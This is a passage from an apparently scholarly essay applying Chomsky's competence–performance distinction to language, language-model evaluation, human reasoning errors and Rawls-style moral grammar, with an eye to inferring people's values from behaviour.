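Even if the hypothesis is right, whether a form is an error depends on the standard used. Burkert and colleagues followed official rules for the written language. Their English sentences test points such as "It is important that he go", where many speakers would say "goes". A linguist describing those speakers' competence could treat "goes" as part of their grammar, just as the unusual handshape for vehicles was part of Simon's. A model that accepted "goes" would fail the test but could still match how those speakers use English.

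## Objections to the competence–performance distinction, and replies

A linguist needs some justification for calling "It is important that he goes" a mistake, or for counting it as part of a speaker's grammar. Critics have argued since the 1960s that Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance gives linguists too much freedom in making this choice, or that it draws the line in the wrong place. Much the same objections apply to an analyst who treats some of a person's choices as evidence of their values and others as mistakes.

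### Explaining away counterexamples

If "performance" covers everything a grammar fails to predict, no sentence can count against any grammar. For example, a linguist could defend the false rule that verbs agree with the nearest noun by calling "The key to the cabinets was rusty" a performance error.

Collins quotes one critic, Behme, who accuses Chomsky of dismissing large amounts of data because they are inconvenient. Some grammarians have a milder version of this worry. *Pullum on the competence-performance distinction* (2015), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, defends Chomsky's distinction, but one researcher objects in the comments that hardly anyone claims to study "performance". According to this researcher, people who study memory or planning describe their work in those terms, and grammarians use the word "performance" mainly to set such topics aside and so close down discussion.

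Campbell (1998), in *Why Chomskyan Linguistics is Antipsychological*, adds that the line between competence and performance can depend on a researcher's interests. A psychologist who wants to know whether a 7-year-old can draw a certain kind of inference treats forgetting the premises as a nuisance. A colleague who studies memory wants to measure the forgetting and treats the child's skill at inference as the nuisance. Campbell objects to neither, since each is only saying what they want to measure. Someone inferring values has less freedom, because whether a woman's cake purchases count as signal or nuisance decides what help she gets.

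The best reply is that linguists need independent evidence for any limit they appeal to. Galileo compared the scientist to a merchant who must subtract the weight of the box to find out how much sugar he has. The merchant can weigh the box instead of choosing a weight that gives the answer he wants. Collins describes Galileo's method as breaking an event into lawful parts and local conditions, then rebuilding the event from both. A linguist who merely discards inconvenient sentences skips the rebuilding. To save the nearest-noun rule, the linguist would need a limit that makes people pick the more distant noun by mistake, presumably more often when they hurry, but readers in a hurry mistakenly pick the nearer one.

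Janet Fodor's work on rhythm, which Collins uses to explain why nested clauses are hard, can be tested in this way. Nested sentences get easier when the innermost clause is very short, as in "The rusty pipes the plumber I hired had tried to fix continue to leak". This fits the rhythm account, but it also fits Gibson and Thomas's memory theory, because "I" doesn't introduce a new person to track. The two accounts make different predictions when the first phrase gets longer. "The rusty old ceiling pipes" adds words to remember, but it makes the sentence easier if it brings the three parts closer to equal length. A simple limit on the number of words in memory would predict that the longer phrase makes the sentence harder.

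The objection is right about linguists who attribute behaviour to "performance" without explaining further. It has less force against a proposed performance limit that evidence could show to be wrong. The memory theory, for example, proved partly wrong when German and Dutch readers noticed the missing verbs that English readers overlooked.

### Variation that speakers know about

Chomsky's ideal speaker belongs to a community where everyone speaks the same way. Real communities vary, and in the 1960s the linguist William Labov showed how orderly the variation can be. He asked staff in three New York department stores where to find something he knew was on the fourth floor, and listened for the "r" in "fourth" and "floor". At Saks, the most expensive store, 62% of the staff pronounced it at least some of the time, compared with 51% at Macy's and about 20% at S. Klein, the cheapest. When Labov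 pretended not to have heard, people repeated themselves more carefully, and many pronounced more r's. Because the variation is so orderly, it would be strange to call either pronunciation a performance error.

Dell Hymes, an anthropologist and linguist, argued in *On Communicative Competence* (1972) that knowing a language takes more than knowing its grammar. A child who could produce any grammatical sentence but had no idea when to say which would hardly count as knowing the language. Hymes called the wider ability communicative competence. He proposed asking whether the grammar allows an utterance, whether people can manage it, whether it suits the occasion, and whether anyone actually says such things. A sentence with three nested clauses is grammatical but more than most listeners can manage.

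Later work measured this kind of knowledge. English speakers can say "She gave the boy a cake" or "She gave a cake to the boy". In *Predicting the Dative Alternation* (2007), Joan Bresnan and colleagues collected 2,360 such sentences from recorded telephone conversations. They fitted a statistical model to predict the word order from facts such as which of the two phrases was longer, which was a pronoun, and which the speakers had already mentioned. The model was right about 94% of the time, compared with 79% for always guessing the first order. Bresnan then asked people to divide 100 points between the two versions of a sentence according to how natural each sounded in context. Their scores tended to rise and fall with the model's probabilities, so speakers seem to know a good deal more than that both orders are possible.

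Frederick Newmeyer had already answered arguments of this type in *Grammar Is Grammar and Usage Is Usage* (2003). The telephone recordings pool speakers from many parts of the United States, and he saw no reason why the habits of a community someone has never met should tell us about that person's grammar. He also thought that grammar only supplies the options, and that people choose between them for reasons of meaning, emphasis or ease. Bresnan and colleagues addressed the first point by checking whether differences between speakers could explain their results, and the pattern held. The second point is harder to settle with data, because both sides can accept the same probabilities and disagree about whether they belong to the grammar or to how people use it.

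*Pullum on the competence-performance distinction* suggests a statistical way of putting Newmeyer's side. Any statistical model has a space of possibilities and a distribution over that space. A theory of competence describes the space, here the two word orders, and a theory of performance describes the distribution, here how often people use each. The post describes this as only a rough first version of the distinction, and it concedes something to Hymes, because speakers have learned the distribution too.

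Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, drops competence altogether. Following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, Borchmann defines language as everything that people say and write. On this view, rules are frequent patterns, exceptions are rare ones, and an error that becomes frequent enough becomes the norm. For instance, the Latin word for 18 meant "two from twenty", but Italian speakers say *diciotto*, from "ten and eight".

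This is a reasonable account of how languages change over centuries, but it works less well for a single speaker at a given time. English readers often prefer a nested sentence with a verb missing, but they can see that something is wrong when asked what each person in the sentence did. Frequency also can't distinguish new grammatical sentences from new ungrammatical ones, since both have a frequency of zero. Borchmann thinks that speakers extend familiar patterns to new cases by analogy. That may be true, but we would still need to know which analogies speakers accept, which is close to what linguists wanted a grammar to explain.

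I would not treat Labov's missing r's or Bresnan's less common word order as noise in any case, and here the objection succeeds.

The competence–performance distinction still holds in a narrower form, between what a grammar allows and how people choose among the options. Someone's purchases can also follow a pattern that is easy to miss. If a woman skips cake on evenings when she has eaten a large lunch, she may be acting on her preferences rather than making a mistake.

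### Learning the limit on nesting

Morten Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald, whose view Collins discusses, think that people learn the limit on nesting from the speech they hear. If so, linguists would have no reason to think speakers have a rule that can apply indefinitely.

One of Collins's two counterarguments is that people can work out what the difficult sentences mean. A defender of the learned limit could reply that people guess the meaning by analogy with easier sentences. They seem to do this with "Many more people have been to Paris than I have", which sounds fine until one asks what it compares. Collins admits that speakers' judgments can't rule out this explanation. He answers that readers don't need an easier sentence to compare a nested one with, and that every current account of relative clauses allows the deeper ones. The second point won't persuade anyone who is proposing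 a different account.

His other counterargument is that people can follow other constructions that are just as rare. They seldom hear anything like "Bill's sister's friend's dog's dinner" or "The boy behind the girl behind the man behind the dog is blonde". If the depth that people hear set the depth that they can understand, they would get lost in these too. Children do have to learn where their language lets a pattern repeat. For example, English speakers can put one possessive inside another in this way, while Spanish has no matching construction. But when children learn that a pattern can repeat, they don't seem to learn a maximum number of repetitions.

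This is a good argument against a theory in which only people's experience of nesting matters, but Collins's examples all add new phrases at one end of the structure, which puts little strain on memory. A theory that combined learned patterns with limited memory would also predict that they are easy. Experience very likely affects how well people handle nesting, as the differences between English, German and Dutch suggest. There is less support for a limit in the grammar itself, since people can exceed it when they work on paper.

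### Judgments are performances too

Linguists revise their rules when speakers' judgments contradict them. In Campbell's example, a set of rules that allows "Bill Clinton is highly improbable to be impeached" has to change because English speakers reject the sentence. But judging a sentence is also a behaviour, and it uses the same memory and attention as talking.

*Pullum on the competence-performance distinction* discusses a related complaint by the linguist Geoffrey Pullum. As the post reads him, Pullum thinks Chomsky made speakers' intuitions the subject matter of linguistics because they are free of the slips and distractions that spoil ordinary speech. Competence would then be performance with the mistakes removed. The post replies that these judgments are only evidence about a grammar and are themselves "complex performances". Their advantage is that they are stable and easy to collect.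 Removing the mistakes from performance wouldn't yield a grammar anyway, since a grammar allows a vast number of sentences that nobody will ever say or judge.

Linguists traditionally relied on their own intuitions and those of a few colleagues, but researchers have tested how stable these judgments are. Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida (2012) put 469 examples from a syntax textbook to 440 people without training in linguistics, and the results matched at least 98% of the textbook's judgments. With Carson Schütze (2013), they then tested 148 contrasts between sentences, randomly sampled from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, on 936 people. They found agreement of about 95%, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points.

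Edward Gibson, Evelina Fedorenko and Steven Piantadosi were not reassured, because textbook examples have already survived years of scrutiny and even a low error rate is a problem when nobody knows which judgments are wrong. If each contrast had an independent 5% chance of failing, an argument based on 20 of them would have a 64% chance of including at least one that failed. They also wanted experiments because these measure how large a difference is, while a linguist's asterisk only marks a sentence as bad.

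This exchange was mostly about noise. A replication rate of 95% means that asking more people usually gives the same answer, but an error that most people share would replicate just as well. English readers' acceptance of the missing verb is one such error. Surveys can therefore test whether linguists' judgments are idiosyncratic, but they can't show whether a judgment reflects the grammar.

### What the ideal speaker leaves out

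Chomsky has described his approach as Galilean, meaning that it looks for simple laws behind messy events and sets aside whatever hides them. For small swings, the time a pendulum takes to go back and forth is

T = 2π√(l/g),

where l is the length of the rod and g the strength of gravity. The formula ignores friction, air and the weight of the rod, so no real pendulum obeys it exactly. It still explains why real pendulums behave nearly as they do, and why a heavier bob makes no difference.

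The ideal speaker is less like a frictionless pendulum than it looks, because Collins denies that grammar alone makes a speaker, whereas a pendulum without friction is still a pendulum. Galileo wanted to know how objects move, regardless of their internal structure, which is what interests Chomsky. The gap between grammar and speech has also widened as the theory has developed. Early grammars at least produced strings of words in order, but in more recent versions the basic structure of a sentence leaves word order open, and nobody can speak without putting words in some order.

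Tienson (1983), in *Linguistic Competence*, anticipated Collins's view of grammar as one component of the mind by contrasting grammar with the ideal gas laws. Those laws describe a perfect gas and don't pick out any part of a real one, whereas a grammar, on Tienson's view, describes processes that exist in every speaker. People understand sentences they have never met before, and there are too many to store. By one estimate Tienson cites, English has at least 10²⁰ sentences of 20 words. Something in the speaker must therefore produce the understanding on the spot, and Tienson takes this to be competence. He doesn't object to the assumption that everyone in the community speaks alike, because a patient linguist could describe each person's grammar separately.

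Campbell doubts that a linguist's rules describe anything in the speaker. A physicist could write equations that fit the baseball pitcher Greg Maddux's excellent sinkerball, but nobody would conclude that Maddux knew the equations. Similarly, rules that correctly sort English sentences from non-sentences needn't be in anyone's head. Campbell adds that such rules don't account for timing or error, so they can't explain how anyone speaks.

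Tienson would agree with part of this, since he sees no reason to say that speakers know the rules of their grammar. Collins points out that a grammar has to do more than sort sentences. "The shooting of the soldiers scared the tourists" can mean that the soldiers fired or that someone shot them, but "The barking of the dogs scared the tourists" has only one reading. In "Sally is eager to please", Sally does the pleasing, and in "Sally is easy to please", someone else does. Listeners understand these differences without instruction, so something in the listeners must account for that understanding.

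Knowing which sentences people accept, and what they take them to mean, doesn't tell us which rules they use. The expressions (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1 give the same value for every x by different steps, and two grammars could likewise produce all the same sentences with the same meanings by different rules. Saul Kripke raised a deeper doubt about whether anything determines which rule a person is following. Collins accepts whichever theory explains the most, without claiming to know how the brain carries it out.

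Linguists do not need the ideal speaker if they have evidence that competence is a separate component. The formula p(R) = π has a similar structure, because the reward function R produces no behaviour until the planner p acts on it. But being able to write the formula is not evidence that a person has a separate reward function and planner.

### Language models and Chomsky's approach

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that language models learned grammar without anything that Chomsky's school had thought necessary. The models' developers gave them no rules of syntax and did not try to separate competence from performance. In early 2023, ChatGPT could turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question by moving the correct "is" to the front. Linguists had long used such questions to argue that children must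 be born expecting sentences to have a nested structure. A version of the much older GPT-2 had scored nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a set of tests that includes centre-embedding.

Piantadosi regards a trained model as a theory of language in its own right. He compares training to the work of a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist could write

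F = α(1/r) + (1 − α)(1/r²)

and look for the value of α that best fits the measurements. A value near 0 would favour the square. Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers instead of one, so Piantadosi sees it as a search through an enormous range of theories. The winning theory is in there somewhere, although researchers have to do a lot of extra work to read it.

The most common reply concerns the amount of data. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than language models need, and they consider this the central mystery of language learning. Piantadosi accepts that the models he discusses saw at least a few thousand times more language than a child does. He cites experiments in which models learned most of English syntax from 10 to 100 million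 words, and he predicts that models with small design changes will learn from as little data as children do.

The *Italian Journal of Linguistics* published a set of responses in 2025. Ramchand (2025) denies that language models undermine the core beliefs of generative grammar, the tradition Chomsky founded, or amount to a better theory. But she urges her colleagues to explain how competence leads to performance, which they have often left to others. *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (2025) also finds that the models do not refute these beliefs, and argues that linguists in this tradition must take up computational and experimental methods. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, thinks the field's troubles come from its limited social ambitions and have little to do with rigour.

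Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, sides with Piantadosi and calls it self-serving to judge models by how well they fit one theory of grammar. He also mentions a finding that is awkward for both camps. Models trained only to predict text tend to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, yet they appear unable to identify which is which when asked. This looks rather like a gap between competence and performance, although the models' developers never set out to create one.

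Piantadosi has a strong case against the claim that nobody could learn grammar from text without built-in rules. His case against the competence–performance distinction itself is weaker, because a model that predicted human writing perfectly would reproduce its errors without marking them as errors.

### Excusing a model's failures

Researchers now apply the distinction to language models. In a well-known example, models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this to a problem with eyesight. A model receives text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters, so the wrong answer is poor evidence that it can't count. More generally, they argue that a failure should lower our confidence in an ability only when we have no better explanation for the failure.

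van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the distinction to guard against errors in both directions. One is to see human abilities in a model too readily. The other is to deny an ability because the model doesn't show it in a human way, or to set a standard that people would fail too. In many comparisons, for example, the human participants get instructions and practice trials, and the model gets neither. But van Duijn and colleagues also report results that are hard to excuse. GPT-4 could decode a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. People also overlook typing errors in predictable sentences, though a gap this large suggests that the model hadn't fully grasped the cipher. Later models that reason step by step do much better, but the effect hasn't disappeared.

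These excuses need the same independent support as a linguist's appeal to memory. The explanation for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" can be tested, because it predicts that a model will count correctly when the letters arrive one at a time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) provides another kind of evidence by showing models the logical errors in their own proofs. The models recognised every error, rated most as trivial, and supplied suitable counterexamples. The counterexamples matter because a model that called every step wrong would also catch all its errors. The paper concludes that the models "know locally" but "forget globally" under the load of producing a whole proof. Speakers can similarly correct their own slips when they hear a recording.

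*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The paper tests models on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. It asks each question in two paired versions and checks whether a model gets both right, both wrong, or only one right. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

| Length of chain | Average accuracy | Right on both or wrong on both | Right on both |
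|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| 1,024 | 73.1% | 67.3% | 56.8% |

GPT-5 did about as well on the longest chains. Average accuracy understates the decline, because GPT-4.1 got one version right and the other wrong on nearly a third of the longest questions. The paper credits both models with reasonably good performance over shorter ranges, but not with competence over the whole range.

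An English speaker who loses track of three nested clauses would fail a test like this one. Chomsky still credits that speaker with the rule, because the speaker can work through the clauses with pencil and paper. A model can be checked the same way by having it write out its intermediate steps. If it then answered both versions of the long questions correctly, its earlier errors would seem to reflect a limit on applying what it had learned. If its answers still contradicted each other, it would more likely have learned something that only works for short chains.

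## Applying the distinction to reasoning and moral judgment

In the 1970s, psychologists began to report that people reason badly in consistent ways. Some philosophers replied that these mistakes were only errors of performance, and that people's underlying competence at reasoning was sound. Others used Chomsky's distinction to study moral judgment. Reasoning and moral judgment are closer than grammar to the problem of inferring values, because in both we want to know whether a person's rules are good as well as what they are.

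### Can experiments show that people are irrational?

Peter Wason's selection task is one of the best-known reasoning experiments. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes a version with four half-covered cards. The visible halves show a circle on the left, no circle on the left, a circle on the right, and no circle on the right. People are asked which cards they must uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. They need to uncover the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right, because only these could break the rule.

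Only 5 of 128 university students got this right. The most common mistakes were to ask for both cards with a visible circle, or just the one with a circle on the left. When researchers showed that the card with no circle on the right had one on the left, many people agreed that it broke the rule but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it. By contrast, a speaker who makes a slip of the tongue usually corrects it at once.

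The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that no such experiment could show people to be irrational. Stich sets out the argument, which has five steps:

1. To say that someone has reasoned badly, we need a norm, meaning a standard of correct reasoning.
2. Philosophers justify norms by people's intuitions about particular inferences. They look for the simplest principles that agree with most of these intuitions.
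3. A psychologist describing people's competence at reasoning looks for the simplest principles behind the same intuitions.
4. Both searches end with the same principles, so people's competence cannot conflict with the norms. If people had a different competence, their intuitions would have supported different norms.
5. Mistakes must therefore come from performance, for example from inattention or limited memory.

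Cohen accepted that people make many mistakes, but he argued that these mistakes can't reveal a faulty competence, just as slips of the tongue can't show that English speakers have the wrong grammar for English.

A different version of Wason's task gives Cohen some support. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose the right envelopes to turn over. They may have known the logic all along, like the reader who can follow nested clauses with pencil and paper. The comparison is imperfect because the envelopes are a new problem with the same logical form, not the original problem tried again with more help. People may know how to catch someone underpaying for postage without knowing any general rule about "if".

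Stich's main objection is that people may not all have the same competence. A French speaker's grammar differs from a Korean speaker's, and Stich sees no reason to assume that reasoning is more uniform. If competence varies, Cohen's method produces several sets of norms and no way to choose between them. Cohen could say that each person's own competence is right for them, or that the majority's is right for everyone. Stich rejects both answers because an inference can be stupid even if it follows the reasoner's own rules or most people's. For example, most people fail to predict that an exceptionally good exam result will usually be followed by a more ordinary one.

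Edward Stein questioned whether the two searches would end in the same place in *Without Good Reason* (1996). Philosophers who choose norms can also consider mathematical proofs and scientific knowledge, and may overrule an intuition as a result. Many people at a roulette table feel that black is due after five reds. A psychologist describing how these people reason would have to include that belief, but nobody who knows the spins are independent would make it a norm.

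Stich proposes judging people's reasoning by the principles that experts accept after careful thought. This works fairly well in statistics, where experts can check proofs and largely agree. It would be much less useful for deciding whether the woman who buys cake wants it, since no one is an expert on that question.

### Testing the explanation from random slips

Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested one version of Cohen's explanation on American university students. They argued that if mistakes come from momentary lapses, someone who makes a mistake on one task should be no more likely than anyone else to make one on another, so scores on different tasks should have a correlation of about 0. In two studies published in 1998, they found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40 between tasks. There were exceptions, and Hitchcock (2000) notes that one of the six pairs in a set of four tasks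 showed no significant correlation.

They also compared the students' reasoning with their scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, which they used as a measure of cognitive ability. In the table, a positive figure means that students with higher SAT scores reasoned better.

| Task | First study (about 180 students) | Second study (about 530 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a conclusion follows, whether or not it is believable | 0.47 | 0.41 |
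| Wason's selection task | 0.39 | Not tested |
| Trusting a large survey over one vivid story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Judging an argument apart from one's own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Telling from data whether two things are related | Not tested | 0.24 |
| Changing one thing at a time to test a hypothesis | Not tested | 0.22 |
| Judging a decision without being swayed by how it turned out | Not tested | 0.17 |
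| Ignoring how easily a bad outcome might have been avoided | Not tested | 0.21 |
| All the second study's tasks combined | Not applicable | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.55 means that SAT scores account for about 30% of the variation in the combined reasoning score (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The true figure may be higher, because a university admits few people with low scores, which narrows the range of scores.

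These correlations are evidence against random slips only if everyone is equally likely to slip. Suppose half the students are careful and slip on 10% of questions, while the other half slip on 40%, and nobody's slips follow any pattern. Scores on two eight-question tests would then correlate at about 0.52, higher than most of the correlations Stanovich and West found. The selection task provides better evidence against random slips, because so many people gave the same few wrong answers, and carelessness alone would have produced a wider range of mistakes.

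The link with ability still leaves Cohen another defence. Stanovich and West distinguished temporary lapses from lasting limits on what a person can work out, but linguists count both as performance, and Cohen sometimes did too. He could say that students with lower scores knew the right principles but had too little working memory to apply them.

Some errors, however, have little to do with ability, so a shortage of mental capacity can't easily explain them. Stanovich and West found almost no link between SAT scores and either overconfidence or the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinions. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report the same for myside bias, the habit of finding more arguments for one's own side than against it. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* adds framing, in which the wording of a question sways the answer, and anchoring,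 in which an irrelevant number does. Both are largely unrelated to intelligence when each person sees only one version of the question.

People may also fail to use the capacity they have. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that scores on the test predicted reasoning errors even after controlling for intelligence. They suggest that it measures how readily people settle for the first answer that comes to mind. Someone who does this resembles the reader who could have noticed a missing verb but didn't check, so these results fit Cohen's view better than the others do.

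### When researchers ask the wrong question or use the wrong norm

An apparent error may also be a sensible answer to a different question. In the Linda problem, people who see "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean that she isn't a feminist. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem, added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the first statement. The share of people who wrongly judged the second statement more probable fell from 85% to 57%, so misreading explains some of the errors but not most of them.

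In another study, Tversky and Paul Slovic had suggested a general test for such disputes. It is evidence for a principle if people are more willing to accept it the better they understand it. Stanovich and West adapted this test by checking which answers the more able students gave. Of 150 students, 121 ranked the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller, and their average SAT score was 82 points below that of the other 29. This supports the usual view that the ranking is a mistake.

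Judging a norm by the answers of more able people gives the wrong result on another problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it always detects the disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease? Out of 1,000 people, about 1 will be a true positive and about 50 will be false positives, so the answer is about 2%. Yet students who answered over 90% had higher ability on average than those who answered under 10%. Stanovich and West took this as a possible sign that the standard norm was inappropriate, and suggested that students near the right answer may have reached it by some other route. But the person in the problem was chosen at random, which makes the calculation hard to dispute. The beliefs of able people are therefore useful evidence about which norm is correct,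 but they don't determine it.

### Rawls's comparison between grammar and justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared describing our sense of justice to describing a speaker's sense of grammar. People can judge countless new cases as just or unjust, often without being able to state the principles they use. Rawls thought a philosopher could look for those principles the way a linguist looks for rules of grammar.

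This requires a way of discarding bad evidence. Rawls relied on considered judgments, which people make in conditions that rule out the usual excuses for a mistake. He set aside judgments people make when they are upset, frightened or hesitant, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The people judging should also know the relevant facts and want to reach the right decision. These conditions are meant to remove performance errors, much as more time or a pencil and paper can for a reader.

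The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail later developed the comparison into a theory of moral competence. Martin (2012) describes the theory's two main arguments in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*. One is that people can judge an unlimited number of new cases, so they must have general rules instead of a list of verdicts. The other is that children acquire a moral sense so quickly and easily that some of it must be innate.

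On Mikhail's theory, the mind analyses an action before judging it. It puts the events in order, works out which caused which, and identifies the good and bad effects. It then separates what the agent intends, as a goal or as a means, from side effects. Finally, it applies moral rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming people. Another rule, the principle of double effect, sometimes allows an action that harms someone as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not one that uses the harm as a means.

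Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, also defend a moral faculty of this kind. They contrast "operative" knowledge, which guides what we do, with "expressed" knowledge, which we can put into words. A baseball player can run to where a ball will land without being able to describe its path. They argue that the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg were wrong to study children's morality mainly through the reasons children gave. This would be like asking a child why we can say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but not "Frank is more foolish than Joe's".

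### What the trolley cases show

Much of the evidence comes from trolley cases, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. In a 2007 study, Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young, Kang-Xing Jin and Mikhail presented four of these cases to thousands of website visitors.

| Action | How the one man dies | His death is | People who called it permissible |
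|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the train onto a side track | He is standing on the side track | A side effect | 85% |
| Push a heavy man off a footbridge | His body stops the train | A means | 12% |
| Turn the train onto a loop that leads back to the five | His body stops the train on the loop | A means | 56% |
| Turn the train onto the same loop, which has a heavy object on it | He is standing in front of the object, which stops the train | A side effect | 72% |

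In both pairs, more people accepted the death as a side effect than as a means. Answers varied little with gender, education, age or religion, and most people couldn't justify answering the cases differently. Hauser and colleagues took this as a sign that people were unconsciously following the principle of double effect, as speakers follow grammar.

The difference between means and side effect may account for only part of the 73-percentage-point gap between the first pair of cases. Pushing someone differs from turning a train in other ways too, including physical contact. The two loop cases are much more alike, and the gap between them is only 16 percentage points.

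The 56% who would send the train round the loop to hit the man are a more serious problem. The principle of double effect forbids this, because the plan works only if his body stops the train. If everyone shared the principle and departed from it only through random error, no more than half should have called the action permissible. A defender of the principle would have to identify a bias towards accepting the action, or conclude that many people have a different rule.

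Martin argues that evidence of this kind means either that Mikhail's theory lists the wrong moral rules or that the mind doesn't make moral judgments in the way the theory describes. The evidence includes differences between men's and women's judgments, and a tendency to favour young people, relatives and members of one's own group. A defender could reply that people have different moral grammars, just as they have different languages. That would fit the data, but it again raises Stich's problem of whose competence should count as correct.

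### Can everyone's moral competence be wrong?

In *Rawls on Justice* (1973), Thomas Nagel made the central objection to Rawls's comparison of moral judgment to grammar. He argued that if all native speakers agree that a sentence is English, then it is, but something that everyone condemns need not be wrong.

Mikhail replies that Nagel overlooks the distinction between competence and performance. Rawls never proposed to accept whatever people agree on, because considered judgments exclude many of their opinions. Linguists don't accept everything speakers agree on either, and they need a theory of grammar to decide which judgments reflect competence. For instance, English readers accept the missing verb, but that judgment doesn't reflect their competence.

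This is a fair correction, but a small change to Nagel's objection meets it. If every English speaker's competence allowed double negatives, then double negatives would be correct English, and there would be nothing further to ask. But if everyone's moral competence, free of slips, condemned marriage between people of different religions, we could still ask whether such marriages were wrong, and the couples would have good reason to say they were not.

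R. M. Hare objected in 1973 that Rawls's method finds out what people think about justice, whereas moral philosophy should find out what is just. On Mikhail's reading, Rawls separated these questions. He used the comparison with grammar to describe the principles people already follow, and to justify principles he asked what rational people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. This answers Hare, but it also means accepting that an accurate description of moral competence is not enough to justify moral principles. The imagined agreement can justify them only if we already accept the moral view that principles are fairer when nobody can tailor them to their own advantage.

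Peter Singer, in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), doubted that intuitions deserve any trust. He suggested they might come from abandoned religions, distorted views about sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. Mikhail's kind of research could help to test such suspicions. If people turned out to object to the footbridge case mainly because of the physical contact, many of them might decide that their own reaction was a poor guide. They would not have made a performance error, because the reaction would be part of their competence.

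Rawls allowed for such changes of mind. He noted that we can't alter the motion of the planets to suit a more attractive theory, but we may revise our moral judgments once we see the principles behind them. He called the result of adjusting principles and judgments to each other reflective equilibrium.

Defenders of the comparison can also limit what they claim for it. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, presents it as a method for studying how people make moral judgments, and leaves aside what they ought to do. That avoids Nagel's objection, but then calling a judgment a performance error doesn't show that the judgment is false. Kimbrough makes this point about work on moral responsibility by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe, who asked people to imagine a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens. When the question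 was abstract, 86% said nobody there could be fully responsible for their actions, but when it described a man who murdered his family, 72% said he was fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe suggested that emotion had interfered with people's usual criteria, but by "error" they meant only a departure from those criteria.

### Moral views inside the filter

Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment may already contain moral views. The requirement to know the facts is the easiest to defend as neutral, because most people would want to revise a judgment that rested on a false belief.

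Setting aside emotional judgments would discard people's reaction to the man who murdered his family and keep their answer to the abstract question. This may be right, but the details of a murder could make people notice something about responsibility that they had missed. To decide, we would need some idea of which features of a case matter, and that is partly a moral question.

The rule against having anything to gain seems obvious for a judge in court. In a society with slavery, it would exclude the slaveholder's opinion that slavery is just, but also the slave's opinion that it isn't. It would also exclude a mother's judgment that she may save her own child before two strangers, although some people think being the child's mother gives her a special reason to do so. Treating her judgment as biased assumes that morality is impartial.

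In an earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls tried to avoid this circularity by describing competent moral judges by their general abilities instead of their opinions. Such judges are reasonably intelligent, well informed and open to argument, and can imagine other people's interests with sympathy. Researchers could measure intelligence and knowledge without taking sides on a moral question, but someone who thinks that outsiders' interests don't matter could fail the sympathy condition because of that opinion.

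Selecting judges by how well they reason wouldn't show which moral judgments are correct either. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* cites several studies in which people with higher scores on that test gave more utilitarian judgments, which favour whatever produces the best overall result. But reflective people may just care less about other considerations, so these findings don't establish that utilitarianism is correct, although Slovic and Tversky's idea might suggest it. No calculation can check their answer, as one can with the medical test.

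In the trolley study, people judged imaginary cases with the facts supplied and nothing to gain. They came close to meeting Rawls's conditions but still split 56 to 44 on the loop case. Meeting these conditions can remove some mistakes without leading everyone to the same answer.

They are also awkward to apply to ordinary preferences. Requiring a calm state of mind would give the plans the woman makes in the morning more weight than her purchases on the way home, but someone who values spontaneity could object. The rule about having nothing to gain makes no sense here, since she has a stake in every choice about her own evenings.

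### Inferring values from other values

Another way to narrow the possibilities is to consider how a person's values are related. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes that we can infer some of a person's values from their other values, as well as from their behaviour. For example, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if they have never encountered one, because we know people generally value their health.

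This works because people value many things as a means to something else. The paper's example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A standard IRL program might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid the flu. de Font-Reaulx would have the program represent her beliefs about what causes what, and calculate the value of an outcome o as

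V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

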